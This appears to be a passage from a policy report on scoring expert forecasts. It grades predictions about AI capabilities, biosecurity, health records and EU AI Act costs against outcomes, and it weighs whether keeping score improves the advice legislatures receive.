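On 10 April 2018 Zuckerberg testified to two U.S. Senate committees. He said he was optimistic that "over a 5- to 10-year period" Facebook would have AI tools that could understand some of the linguistic nuances of content and be "more accurate in flagging things for our system". He said the error rate at the time was higher than he liked. The Senate record gives no figure for that rate, so there is no baseline for measuring improvement.

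Journalists reported a bolder claim than Zuckerberg had made. Quartz wrote that AI could take "a primary role" in detecting hate speech. According to the Times of Israel article *Zuckerberg*, he had predicted tools that would stop hate speech before it spread. A grader working from news reports would score him on something he hadn't said.

Facebook's own figures seem to support him, but they cover only the hate speech Facebook removed and leave out whatever it missed. The share of removed hate speech that its software found before any user reported it rose from 38 percent in early 2018 to about 95 percent by mid-2020. If Facebook removed 50 of 1,000 hateful posts, and software flagged 48 of those 50 first, the figure would be 96 percent even though 950 posts were still there. Zuckerberg used the same kind of figure at the hearing, when he said that AI had flagged 99 percent of the Islamic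 State and al-Qaeda content Facebook took down.

In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook staff had estimated in internal documents that automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3 to 5 percent of views of hate speech. Facebook replied that hate speech made up a tiny and falling share of what people saw. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, said its automated systems were making too many mistakes and that it would act on less serious violations only after users reported them.

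One fair grader could mark Zuckerberg's prediction correct because he promised only better tools that could handle "some" nuances, and language models can now explain why a phrase is a slur in one sentence and harmless in another. A second could leave it open until April 2028, when his ten-year period ends, because nobody outside Meta can check whether the error rate has fallen across languages. A third might say he was too pessimistic because the tools came sooner than he predicted.

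Graders could also disagree about how difficult the prediction was. Experts quoted by NDTV at the time thought everyday hate speech was much subtler and harder to police than terrorist propaganda, which suggests the forecast was bold. But the tools were very likely to become more accurate within ten years. I'm inclined to call the prediction right and easy, but a committee needs that judgment from graders who published their criteria first. A harder prediction would have specified the share of hateful posts the tools would catch in each of ten named languages, with a limit on false alarms.

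### AI and biological weapons, July 2023

Amodei gave senators two versions of his warning. In his written testimony, he saw a substantial risk that in two to three years AI systems could fill in all the missing steps in producing a biological weapon, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left that condition out of his spoken remarks, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee record. Senator Blumenthal, who had read the written version, shortened the timeline to two years. The longer, three-year timeline ended in July 2026.

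The early evidence was mostly reassuring. In January 2024 RAND published a test in which teams planned a mock biological attack, and teams with a language model did not do statistically significantly better than those with only the internet. Later models were more capable, and in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a product that July.

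Those decisions came within the three years, and one grader could reasonably count them as confirming the warning. Another could object that "couldn't rule out" is much weaker than "all the missing pieces", and that practical laboratory skill may matter as much as knowledge. Both would rely heavily on the companies' own tests. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its head was right, but also a commercial interest in models that need fewer restrictions. Much of the evidence is secret for good reason. Amodei only outlined his company's research and offered senators a private briefing, so a full grading would need people with security clearance.

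Graders could also disagree about whether the written condition was met. Some developers did add safeguards, so a strict grader might discard the forecast. But Amodei also warned that people could steal models or adapt open ones, and safeguards on one company's product don't prevent that. The condition was partly met, as with the Swedish solvent ban. Testing models with their safeguards switched off would avoid this problem by measuring what the systems can do.

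Even graders who agree about the outcome could give very different Brier scores, depending on how they read "substantial risk":

| Probability the grader assigns to the phrase | Score if the capability arrived | Score if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The same testimony contains claims that are easier to check. Amodei said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. He multiplied these together as a rough measure of an AI system's power, and didn't expect the trend to slow soon. His figures imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 180 to 8,000 times over three years. The range is very wide, but a grader could test each of the three rates without knowing any biology.

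### RAND and electronic health records

Organisations occasionally revisit their own influential forecasts. In 2005 RAND researchers estimated that electronic health records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. Companies that sold such systems, including General Electric and Cerner, had helped pay for the study. Supporters of public spending on health records cited the figure, and in 2009 Congress approved tens of billions of dollars in incentives for doctors and hospitals.

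The Congressional Budget Office had criticised the estimate in 2008 because RAND had calculated what the technology could save in favourable conditions, not what it was likely to save. The original paper did say that the savings were unlikely without wider changes to health care, but the $81 billion figure was cited more widely than that condition.

In 2013 two other RAND researchers, Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, revisited the forecast in the journal *Health Affairs*. They found that evidence on efficiency and safety was mixed and that annual health spending had risen by about $800 billion. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and couldn't exchange data, and hospitals that hadn't changed how they worked.

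The rise in spending doesn't refute the forecast, because spending might have risen even more without electronic records. Kellermann and Jones were also partly defending the original promise, since each of their explanations implies that the forecast's conditions hadn't been met. Slow adoption soon became a weak excuse, because nearly all American hospitals had a certified system within a few years. Still, RAND told readers that a forecast it was known for hadn't come true and explained why, which few of the people who had quoted the forecast had any reason to do.

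### Would scoring make witnesses less candid?

Most witnesses appear voluntarily. If a committee scored them, some might decline to testify, and company lawyers might remove every forecast from the others' testimony. Senators would then hear fewer and vaguer warnings.

This worry is most serious for rare disasters. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A witness who says 10 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and one who says zero has an expected score of 0.10. Lower is better, so honesty improves the expected score only slightly. Nine times out of ten there will be no catastrophe, and the witness who said zero will have the better score. Anyone who cared about their reputation over the next few years would be tempted to say zero.

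A committee could reduce the temptation by not publishing scores for people with only a handful of forecasts. It could instead pool forecasts by subject or type of witness to find out, for example, whether academics predict companies' compliance costs better than the companies do. Senators would learn less about each witness, but pooling would also protect junior researchers, who have more to lose from one bad score than a chief executive does.

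Vagueness is easier to deal with. If graders skip every claim they can't settle, a witness can avoid a bad record by saying nothing definite. Publishing the share of each witness's claims that were clear enough to grade would make this visible.

The present system doesn't reward candour much either. A witness who exaggerates gets attention and faces few consequences for being wrong later. RAND's second look at health records doesn't seem to have ruined its standing, since ten years later Amodei cited testimony by its head in support of his own. Witnesses may not be able to avoid grading for long. Karpathy expects future models to examine everything people write today, because it will cost almost nothing. Anyone will be able to grade a hearing for a few dollars, using whatever criteria they like, so a witness might prefer rules agreed in advance.

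A committee could also test the objection by telling a random half of its witnesses over one year that it would check their forecasts later, and telling the others nothing. It could then compare how many people in each group declined to appear, how many forecasts the rest made, and how precise those forecasts were.

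## How have forecasts about AI fared so far?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve, often by a wide margin. Their forecasts are easier to check than Zuckerberg's prediction about hate speech, because since 2021 several groups have collected AI forecasts with probabilities, dates and resolution criteria. Most forecasts about how widely people will use AI or what AI laws will cost can't be scored yet.

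### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants and 172 questions about threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some participants were experts in these subjects. Others were superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the near future well held different views about the distant future.

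By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
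| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the superforecasters had been well calibrated, about one in ten results like these would have happened, but all four did. This is weaker evidence of poor calibration than four independent mistakes would be, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong.

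The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI because they expected more progress, but the same optimism made them less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

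Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual participants didn't beat two baseline forecasts, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". These baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Always predicting "no tornado" beat Finley's hit rate for a similar reason. A government that relied on "nothing will change" would have scored well on average but missed the rise of capable language models.

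The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the past trend. For a legislative committee, this suggests that the median of ten witnesses' estimates is usually a safer guide than the most impressive witness's estimate, though it might be no more accurate than extending the trend.

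The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose warnings about the distant future to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Perhaps skill at forecasting test scores doesn't carry over to forecasting catastrophes, or perhaps 38 questions are too few to detect a link. Either way, a good recent record is little reason to prefer one person's estimate of extinction risk to another's. The same caution applies to newer forecasts, such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, where experts and superforecasters think AI will more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050.

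The tournament's AI results match those of two earlier contests. In 2021 and again in 2022, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and both times progress was faster than they expected. It is much less clear which group underestimated progress the most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that it was superforecasters from the company Hypermind, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters hadn't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

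### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The organisers chose the kind of people policymakers would consult. They also survey superforecasters and members of the public so that they can later test whether expertise helped.

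Each question comes with background information, any available past figures, and usually resolution criteria. If the answer is a quantity, panellists give a middle estimate and often a range they think has a 50 percent chance of containing the true figure. A grader can check these ranges the same way as an agency's cost ranges.

Some questions have no objective answer. For one of these, the organisers described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each description in December of that year. They then reported the average answer for "rapid" as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, although a predicted share of panellists is not a probability. Suppose a panellist is certain that progress will land on the border between moderate and rapid, and that colleagues will split evenly. That panellist would answer 50 percent for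 "rapid" without believing that rapid progress had a 50 percent chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after a critic who writes as "titotal" pointed out the problem, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Most of the panel's questions run to 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few have been settled. Two forecasts about AI capabilities already look too low, or close to it.

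In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. Each problem counts for almost seven points, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but the 14 percent forecast was still too low.

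The other forecast was about the length of tasks that AI can complete. The research group METR measures a software task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks an AI system can complete with an 80 percent success rate. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model called Mythos. Most of the rise the experts had expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

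### Did AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time the panel was surveyed in August and September 2025. The panel forecast whether AI would solve one of the remaining six, or "substantially assist" in solving it, by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's probabilities as 10, 20 and 60 percent. The experts disagreed widely. For 2027, the middle half gave probabilities from 3 to 20 percent, and one in ten gave about 45 percent or more. Sceptics argued that these problems needed deep new ideas and that AI could only apply known techniques. They also pointed out how rarely anyone had solved one.

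The historical rate of one solution in 25 years gives a baseline forecast. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within $t$ years is $1 - e^{-t/25}$.

| Deadline | Median expert | Baseline (any solution) | Expert's Brier score if yes | Expert's Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 19% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
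| End of 2040 | 60% | 46% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

For the two earlier dates, the experts' forecasts almost exactly matched what the historical rate would give if AI helped with every solution. The baseline uses no information about AI, which was a serious weakness here.

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to find the proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check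 every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two independent Lean organisations endorsed the proof the next day.

Under the panel's criteria, the forecast question resolves as "yes" rather than "no" only if there are credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

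The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement that a proof had been "found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance. A lenient grader could treat this as the required report, though a strict one could object that Clay was describing an announcement. Clay also wrote that reaching the "required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous and that it would not rush its evaluation.

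The criteria require a report of a solution and don't mention the prize. Several sceptics on the panel had nevertheless expected Clay's rules to make their forecasts correct, because at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and a prize. That would rule out a prize for either proof before the end of 2027.

The test of substantial help is also hard to apply. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He also works for Claude's maker, which is a good reason to want five outside mathematicians. For Navier-Stokes, both OpenAI and a rival team built on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed without AI. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the work themselves, and a specialist might think they eventually would have. The European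 Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper describes the proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

The Riemann proof is easier to count as a "yes", since mathematicians had been trying to find one for 167 years. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published a decision, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has until the end of 2027 to issue a clearer report. The median expert's score for the first deadline will be either 0.81 or 0.01, depending on how a grader interprets a few sentences from Clay. Yet the forecast was meant to be about whether AI could do mathematics of this kind by 2027, and the sceptics were wrong about that.

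Other forecasters answered questions with different criteria. On the website Metaculus, where members of the public make forecasts, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38 percent in November 2025. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), also on Metaculus, is stricter. It requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish its proof. The median date was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. A library of 17 million lines of code with no accompanying paper wouldn't meet that standard, even if it were correct.

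### The biosecurity study

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, in which experts on biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

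Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. But by the time the study came out, tests had shown that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, did as well as the top team.

This was a written test, so it doesn't show that o3 could guide a beginner through making a virus, which is closer to what Amodei warned senators about. But the forecast depended only on the test score, which AI had reached. By the experts' own figures, the risk was therefore five times as high as their estimate for the present. They thought a combination of safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA would bring it back down to about 0.4 percent. A minister who had accepted the experts' dates would have seen no urgent need for either measure.

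The 1.5 percent figure is much harder to score than the date. Ten years without incident would be only weak evidence against it, as with the early warnings about recombinant DNA.

### A report that grades itself

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's predictions. Few commentators on AI do this. Of 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the team marked 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses.

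The success rate is 48 percent if partial hits count as misses, 57 percent if they count as half, and 67 percent if they count in full. The team defines a partial hit as a prediction that was "directionally right" but failed a specific condition. A stricter grader would call most of these misses, since the conditions made the predictions checkable. How partial hits are counted matters most for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

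The team has published results by topic for the predictions it made up to 2024, giving half credit for partial hits. Predictions about companies' products and the adoption of AI scored 75 percent, those about research 63 percent, those about hardware 44 percent, and those about geopolitics and investment 38 percent each. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so changing one verdict could move either score by up to 25 points.

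Many of the team's wrong predictions were too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That didn't happen until about 2022. The team also predicted takeovers of chip companies that never went through. But it underestimated investors' interest in humanoid robots, which it expected to fade.

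The team admits that readers should be suspicious of the partial hits. To address this, it leaves the original wording alone and publishes a reason for every verdict, so anyone can regrade the list. That makes deliberate cheating hard, but the same people still choose what to predict, write the predictions and decide what counts as a hit. Butler and Henriques graded their own forecast of hormone use on dairy farms, and their example shows how easily honest people can find a comparison that makes their forecast look good.

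Another weakness, besides self-grading, is that the predictions have no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the team knew which ones were unlikely to come true. The team reasonably argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its predictions are about unusual events, but it doesn't offer a better one. Before each report, an outsider could give a probability for every prediction, and the team's number of successes could then be compared with the number the outsider expected.

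### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published the impact assessment for its AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. The makers of these systems must, among other things, test them, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee them.

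The Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. It forecast that an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into line with the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. Together, these costs are 5 to 9 percent of the price. The Commission also expected organisations using such a system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

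As with the GDPR forecast, the headline figure left out a large cost. The act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. The Commission's supporting study estimated that a firm starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Many firms already have one, so it would be wrong to add the whole sum to every system. But for a start-up without one, this cost would be far larger than all the costs in the headline figure.

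The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of technology, used the same supporting study in 2021 to predict that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The consultants objected, correctly, that the Center had applied the cost of high-risk systems to AI spending in general and had assumed that firms weren't already doing any of the required work. Still, the two groups reached very different totals from the same unit costs, mainly because they disagreed about how many systems those costs applied to.

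Later estimates of the high-risk share were higher than the Commission's. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, examined 106 systems. It classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, but couldn't classify the other 40 percent, so the true share in that sample could have been from 18 to 58 percent. In an earlier survey that it helped run, a third of AI start-ups expected their own systems to be high-risk. Neither study used a random sample of European AI, and start-ups lobbying against a draft law have some reason to give high estimates. The unclassified 40 percent is the more useful finding, because nobody can forecast the share accurately if specialists can't tell which systems are high-risk.

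These later figures are all forecasts or classifications from before the high-risk rules applied, not outcomes, and lawmakers changed the rules in the meantime. The final act, passed in 2024, exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, which should lower the high-risk share. It also adds duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and the 2021 assessment didn't estimate the cost of those duties.

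Delays have made the forecast even harder to test. The Commission forecast costs for 2025, but under the final act most high-risk duties weren't due to start until August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them again, to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It made this proposal in one of the "omnibus" packages that had no impact assessment.

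The act requires a full evaluation by August 2029. On the original timetable, evaluators would have had three years of compliance costs to study. With the delay, they would have about 20 months, and only a year for AI inside products. Some firms will have spent money preparing for August 2026, while others waited. Evaluators will miss this early spending if they count only costs from after the new start date, and if they include it, they will have to decide how much of it was wasted because of the delay.

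The European Commission's forecast of the share of AI systems that would be high-risk may never be properly tested, because nobody counts all the AI systems in Europe. The AI Act requires makers to register many kinds of high-risk system in an EU database, so those can be counted. The Commission could have forecast the number of registrations instead.

### Do the errors run one way?

When forecasters have been wrong about AI's capabilities, they have mostly underestimated them. This happened in Steinhardt's contests, in the 2022 tournament, on the programming test, in mathematics and in the biosecurity study. The forecasters included superforecasters, machine-learning researchers and biologists, so the errors were not limited to one profession.

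But the tally exaggerates the pattern, because underestimates of AI progress show up sooner than overestimates. If an expert predicts that AI will first pass a test in 2030, a pass in 2026 immediately shows that the forecast was wrong, but if AI won't pass until 2035, nobody can mark the forecast wrong until the end of 2030. A count made in 2026 will therefore find too many underestimates among forecasts with distant deadlines, including those about the Millennium problems and the virology test. The MATH and MMLU forecasts are better evidence, because graders could check them on a fixed date whether they were too high or too low.

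Some people also forecast capabilities well. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story in which text predictors become chatbots and then agents. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) thinks that the story's technical predictions mostly held up and that its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo attributes the technical success to people who took trends on graphs seriously even when the result sounded like science fiction. That fits older studies of technology forecasts, in which forecasts based on trend data did well. However, people remember Kokotajlo's story because so much of it came true, and nobody has counted the bolder stories from 2021 that failed.

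The leaders of AI companies may turn out to have made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it around 2050. Under the panel's definition, the system must outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all their desk work, in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The leaders and the experts can both be right only if they are predicting different things, which they may be.

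It is plausible but unproven that forecasters overestimate AI adoption. The strongest evidence for this in the 2022 tournament comes from hydrogen and carbon capture, which need expensive plants and willing buyers. Software is cheaper to distribute, and the State of AI Report predicted companies' products and adoption more accurately than any other topic.

Adoption is also measured less reliably than test scores. The median expert on the panel predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030. The organisers had told panellists that the current figure was 2 percent, but a later version of the study behind it gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent. Some panellists who answered 18 percent may have been predicting a ninefold increase, and would have answered differently if they had seen 4.1 percent, the midpoint of that range.

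American agencies tended to overstate the benefits of older rules, but there is no scored set of forecasts about the effects of AI laws for comparison. An early check on forecasts of AI adoption will come at the end of 2027. The panel's median forecasts for that year are that AI will use 4 percent of American electricity and that drugs discovered with AI will bring in 1.6 percent of the sales of newly approved drugs.

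## Does keeping score make advice better?

Scoring forecasts takes a lot of work, and it is only worthwhile if it makes advisers more accurate, helps decision makers choose better advisers, or improves decisions. There is fairly good evidence that people forecast better when somebody scores them, at least on questions whose answers are known within about a year. Scores can also identify the better forecasters, but people often ignore the scores. Hardly anyone has tested whether scoring improves decisions.

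### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known study of expert forecasts. Over about two decades, he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of future events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analyses more than 80,000 of these estimates. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

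In Tetlock's study, many experts whose predictions were wrong said that they had almost been right, that only their timing was off, or that something unforeseeable had got in the way. Some also remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they really had. So showing experts their mistakes years later doesn't guarantee that they will learn from them. But Tetlock had no comparison group of experts who weren't scored, so we can't tell from his study whether scoring helped a little.

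### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, started a forecasting tournament between five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

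The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive either about 45 minutes of training in probability or none. Among other things, the training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before. The table shows scores, on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of each question in the second year.

| Group | Brier score | Improvement on untrained individuals |
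|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.39 | |
| Trained, alone | 0.36 | 8% |
| Untrained, in a team | 0.32 | 18% |
| Trained, in a team | 0.28 | 28% |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 | 51% |

The researchers picked the superforecasters for their results, taking the top 2 percent from the first year, and put them together in elite teams. If those results had just been luck, their scores should have slipped in the second year, but they didn't. However, the superforecasters also worked much harder than the others, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. It is hard to say how much of their lead came from talent, good teammates or effort.

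The benefits of training and teams are in dispute too. Participants could choose which questions to answer and when, so someone who picked easy questions and waited until the answer was nearly clear would look skilled. Hauenstein and colleagues adjusted for these choices in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024) and found that the benefits mostly shrank or disappeared, and sometimes reversed. Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing the right questions and the right time to answer them is part of the skill, and proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

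The objection is serious for policy advice, because a minister chooses the question and may need the answer today. The original results are only partly reassuring. In the first year, trained teams already scored better than untrained individuals in the first week of a question (0.35 against 0.44), before they could gain much by waiting, but they may still have chosen easier questions.

A more basic problem with using these results as evidence for keeping score is that everyone received scores, including the untrained volunteers who worked alone. The experiments show what training and teamwork add when forecasters are already being scored.

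### Answering for results or for reasoning

In the tournament's fourth year, the Good Judgment researchers tested whether forecasters should be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. They told one randomly chosen group that only accuracy counted. They graded another on its reasoning, based on how other forecasters rated its written explanations and how well it followed habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. They graded a third group equally on accuracy and reasoning.

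The researchers then averaged each group's forecasts on 135 questions over ten months. The group accountable for results scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the group accountable for reasoning 0.33, where lower is better. The results group's lead grew during the season, which suggests its members were learning from outcomes. The differences between typical individuals from each group were smaller.

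Another group received no scores or feedback, and its averaged forecasts scored 0.41, much worse than 0.28. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of keeping score. But the researchers recruited this group separately, with looser entry requirements, so its members may have been weaker forecasters from the start. They also had no training, though that probably mattered little, because among people held accountable for their results, the averaged forecasts of the trained and untrained were about equally accurate.

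Holding forecasters accountable for their reasoning had one clear advantage, which was that their explanations influenced outsiders the most. Outsiders changed their forecasts 10.6 percent of the time after reading this group's explanations, compared with 9.9 percent for the mixed group's and 8.2 percent for the results group's. About 85 percent of these changes were improvements, whichever group had written the explanation. A legislative committee needs advice it can both understand and trust, so the mixed system might suit it best.

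### Why scores can make people cautious

Earlier laboratory research had mostly found it better to judge people on their reasoning than on their results. In some of those experiments, people who were judged only on results stuck with failing investments or thought less carefully. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their results.

Judging people by results can also be unfair, because a sensible forecast can turn out badly. In September 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the past rate of such clashes, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored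 1.44 on that question, where 2 is the worst possible score, and did worse than untrained individuals.

An adviser who could lose a job over one such miss has good reason to make vague predictions or keep probabilities close to 50 percent. The adviser may also seek protection by agreeing with the boss. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Tetlock, notes that accountability sometimes makes people conform to the views of those they answer to.

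Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, say that critics blame intelligence agencies both for missing threats and for raising false alarms, even when nobody could have predicted the outcome. American agencies were blamed for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001 and, within a few years, for raising a false alarm about Iraq's supposed weapons. An agency that reacts to each failure by trying to avoid the same mistake may only replace one kind of error with the other.

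Canadian intelligence analysts seem to have been too cautious. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but their probabilities weren't extreme enough, especially in forecasts that mattered more for policy. Fear of blame would explain this, though the study didn't test motives.

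The Brier score favours honest probabilities, so it doesn't reward this kind of caution in the long run. An analyst who believes an event has a 95 percent chance but says 80 percent to be safe will score worse over hundreds of such forecasts. But if managers only notice the one time in 20 when the event doesn't happen, the analyst is better off having said 80 percent. Scores are less likely to make people defensive if managers look at long records and ignore single misses.

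Mandel and Barnes also found that they could make the forecasts more accurate by mechanically moving the probabilities away from 50 percent. An agency can work out this correction only if it has kept its old forecasts. It is unclear whether the Canadian government adopted the correction, and the study doesn't show that scoring made the analysts themselves more accurate.

Technology policy may be a particularly bad place to rely on accountability alone. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't improve judgments, and sometimes made them worse, when tasks were politically charged or involved a lot of chance.

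### Budget offices that publish their errors

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts the US budget for Congress, compares its projections with the results every year. CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection of the 2025 deficit was $214 billion too high, or 0.7 percent of GDP, compared with an average error of 1.1 percent since 1985.

CBO's projections assume that current laws will stay in place. If Congress passes a new law, CBO adds its own estimate of that law's effects to the old projection before scoring the projection's accuracy. CBO therefore isn't penalized for failing to predict what Congress would do, but its errors in estimating the law's cost still count.

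CBO doesn't make this adjustment for decisions by the president, so the new tariffs of 2025 count as a forecasting error. Customs duties came in $119 billion above the projection. CBO also reports the deficit error excluding customs duties, which was only $95 billion. Evaluators of the EU's AI Act could use a similar method to separate errors in cost forecasts from the effects of later changes to the law, if the Commission estimated the effect of each change.

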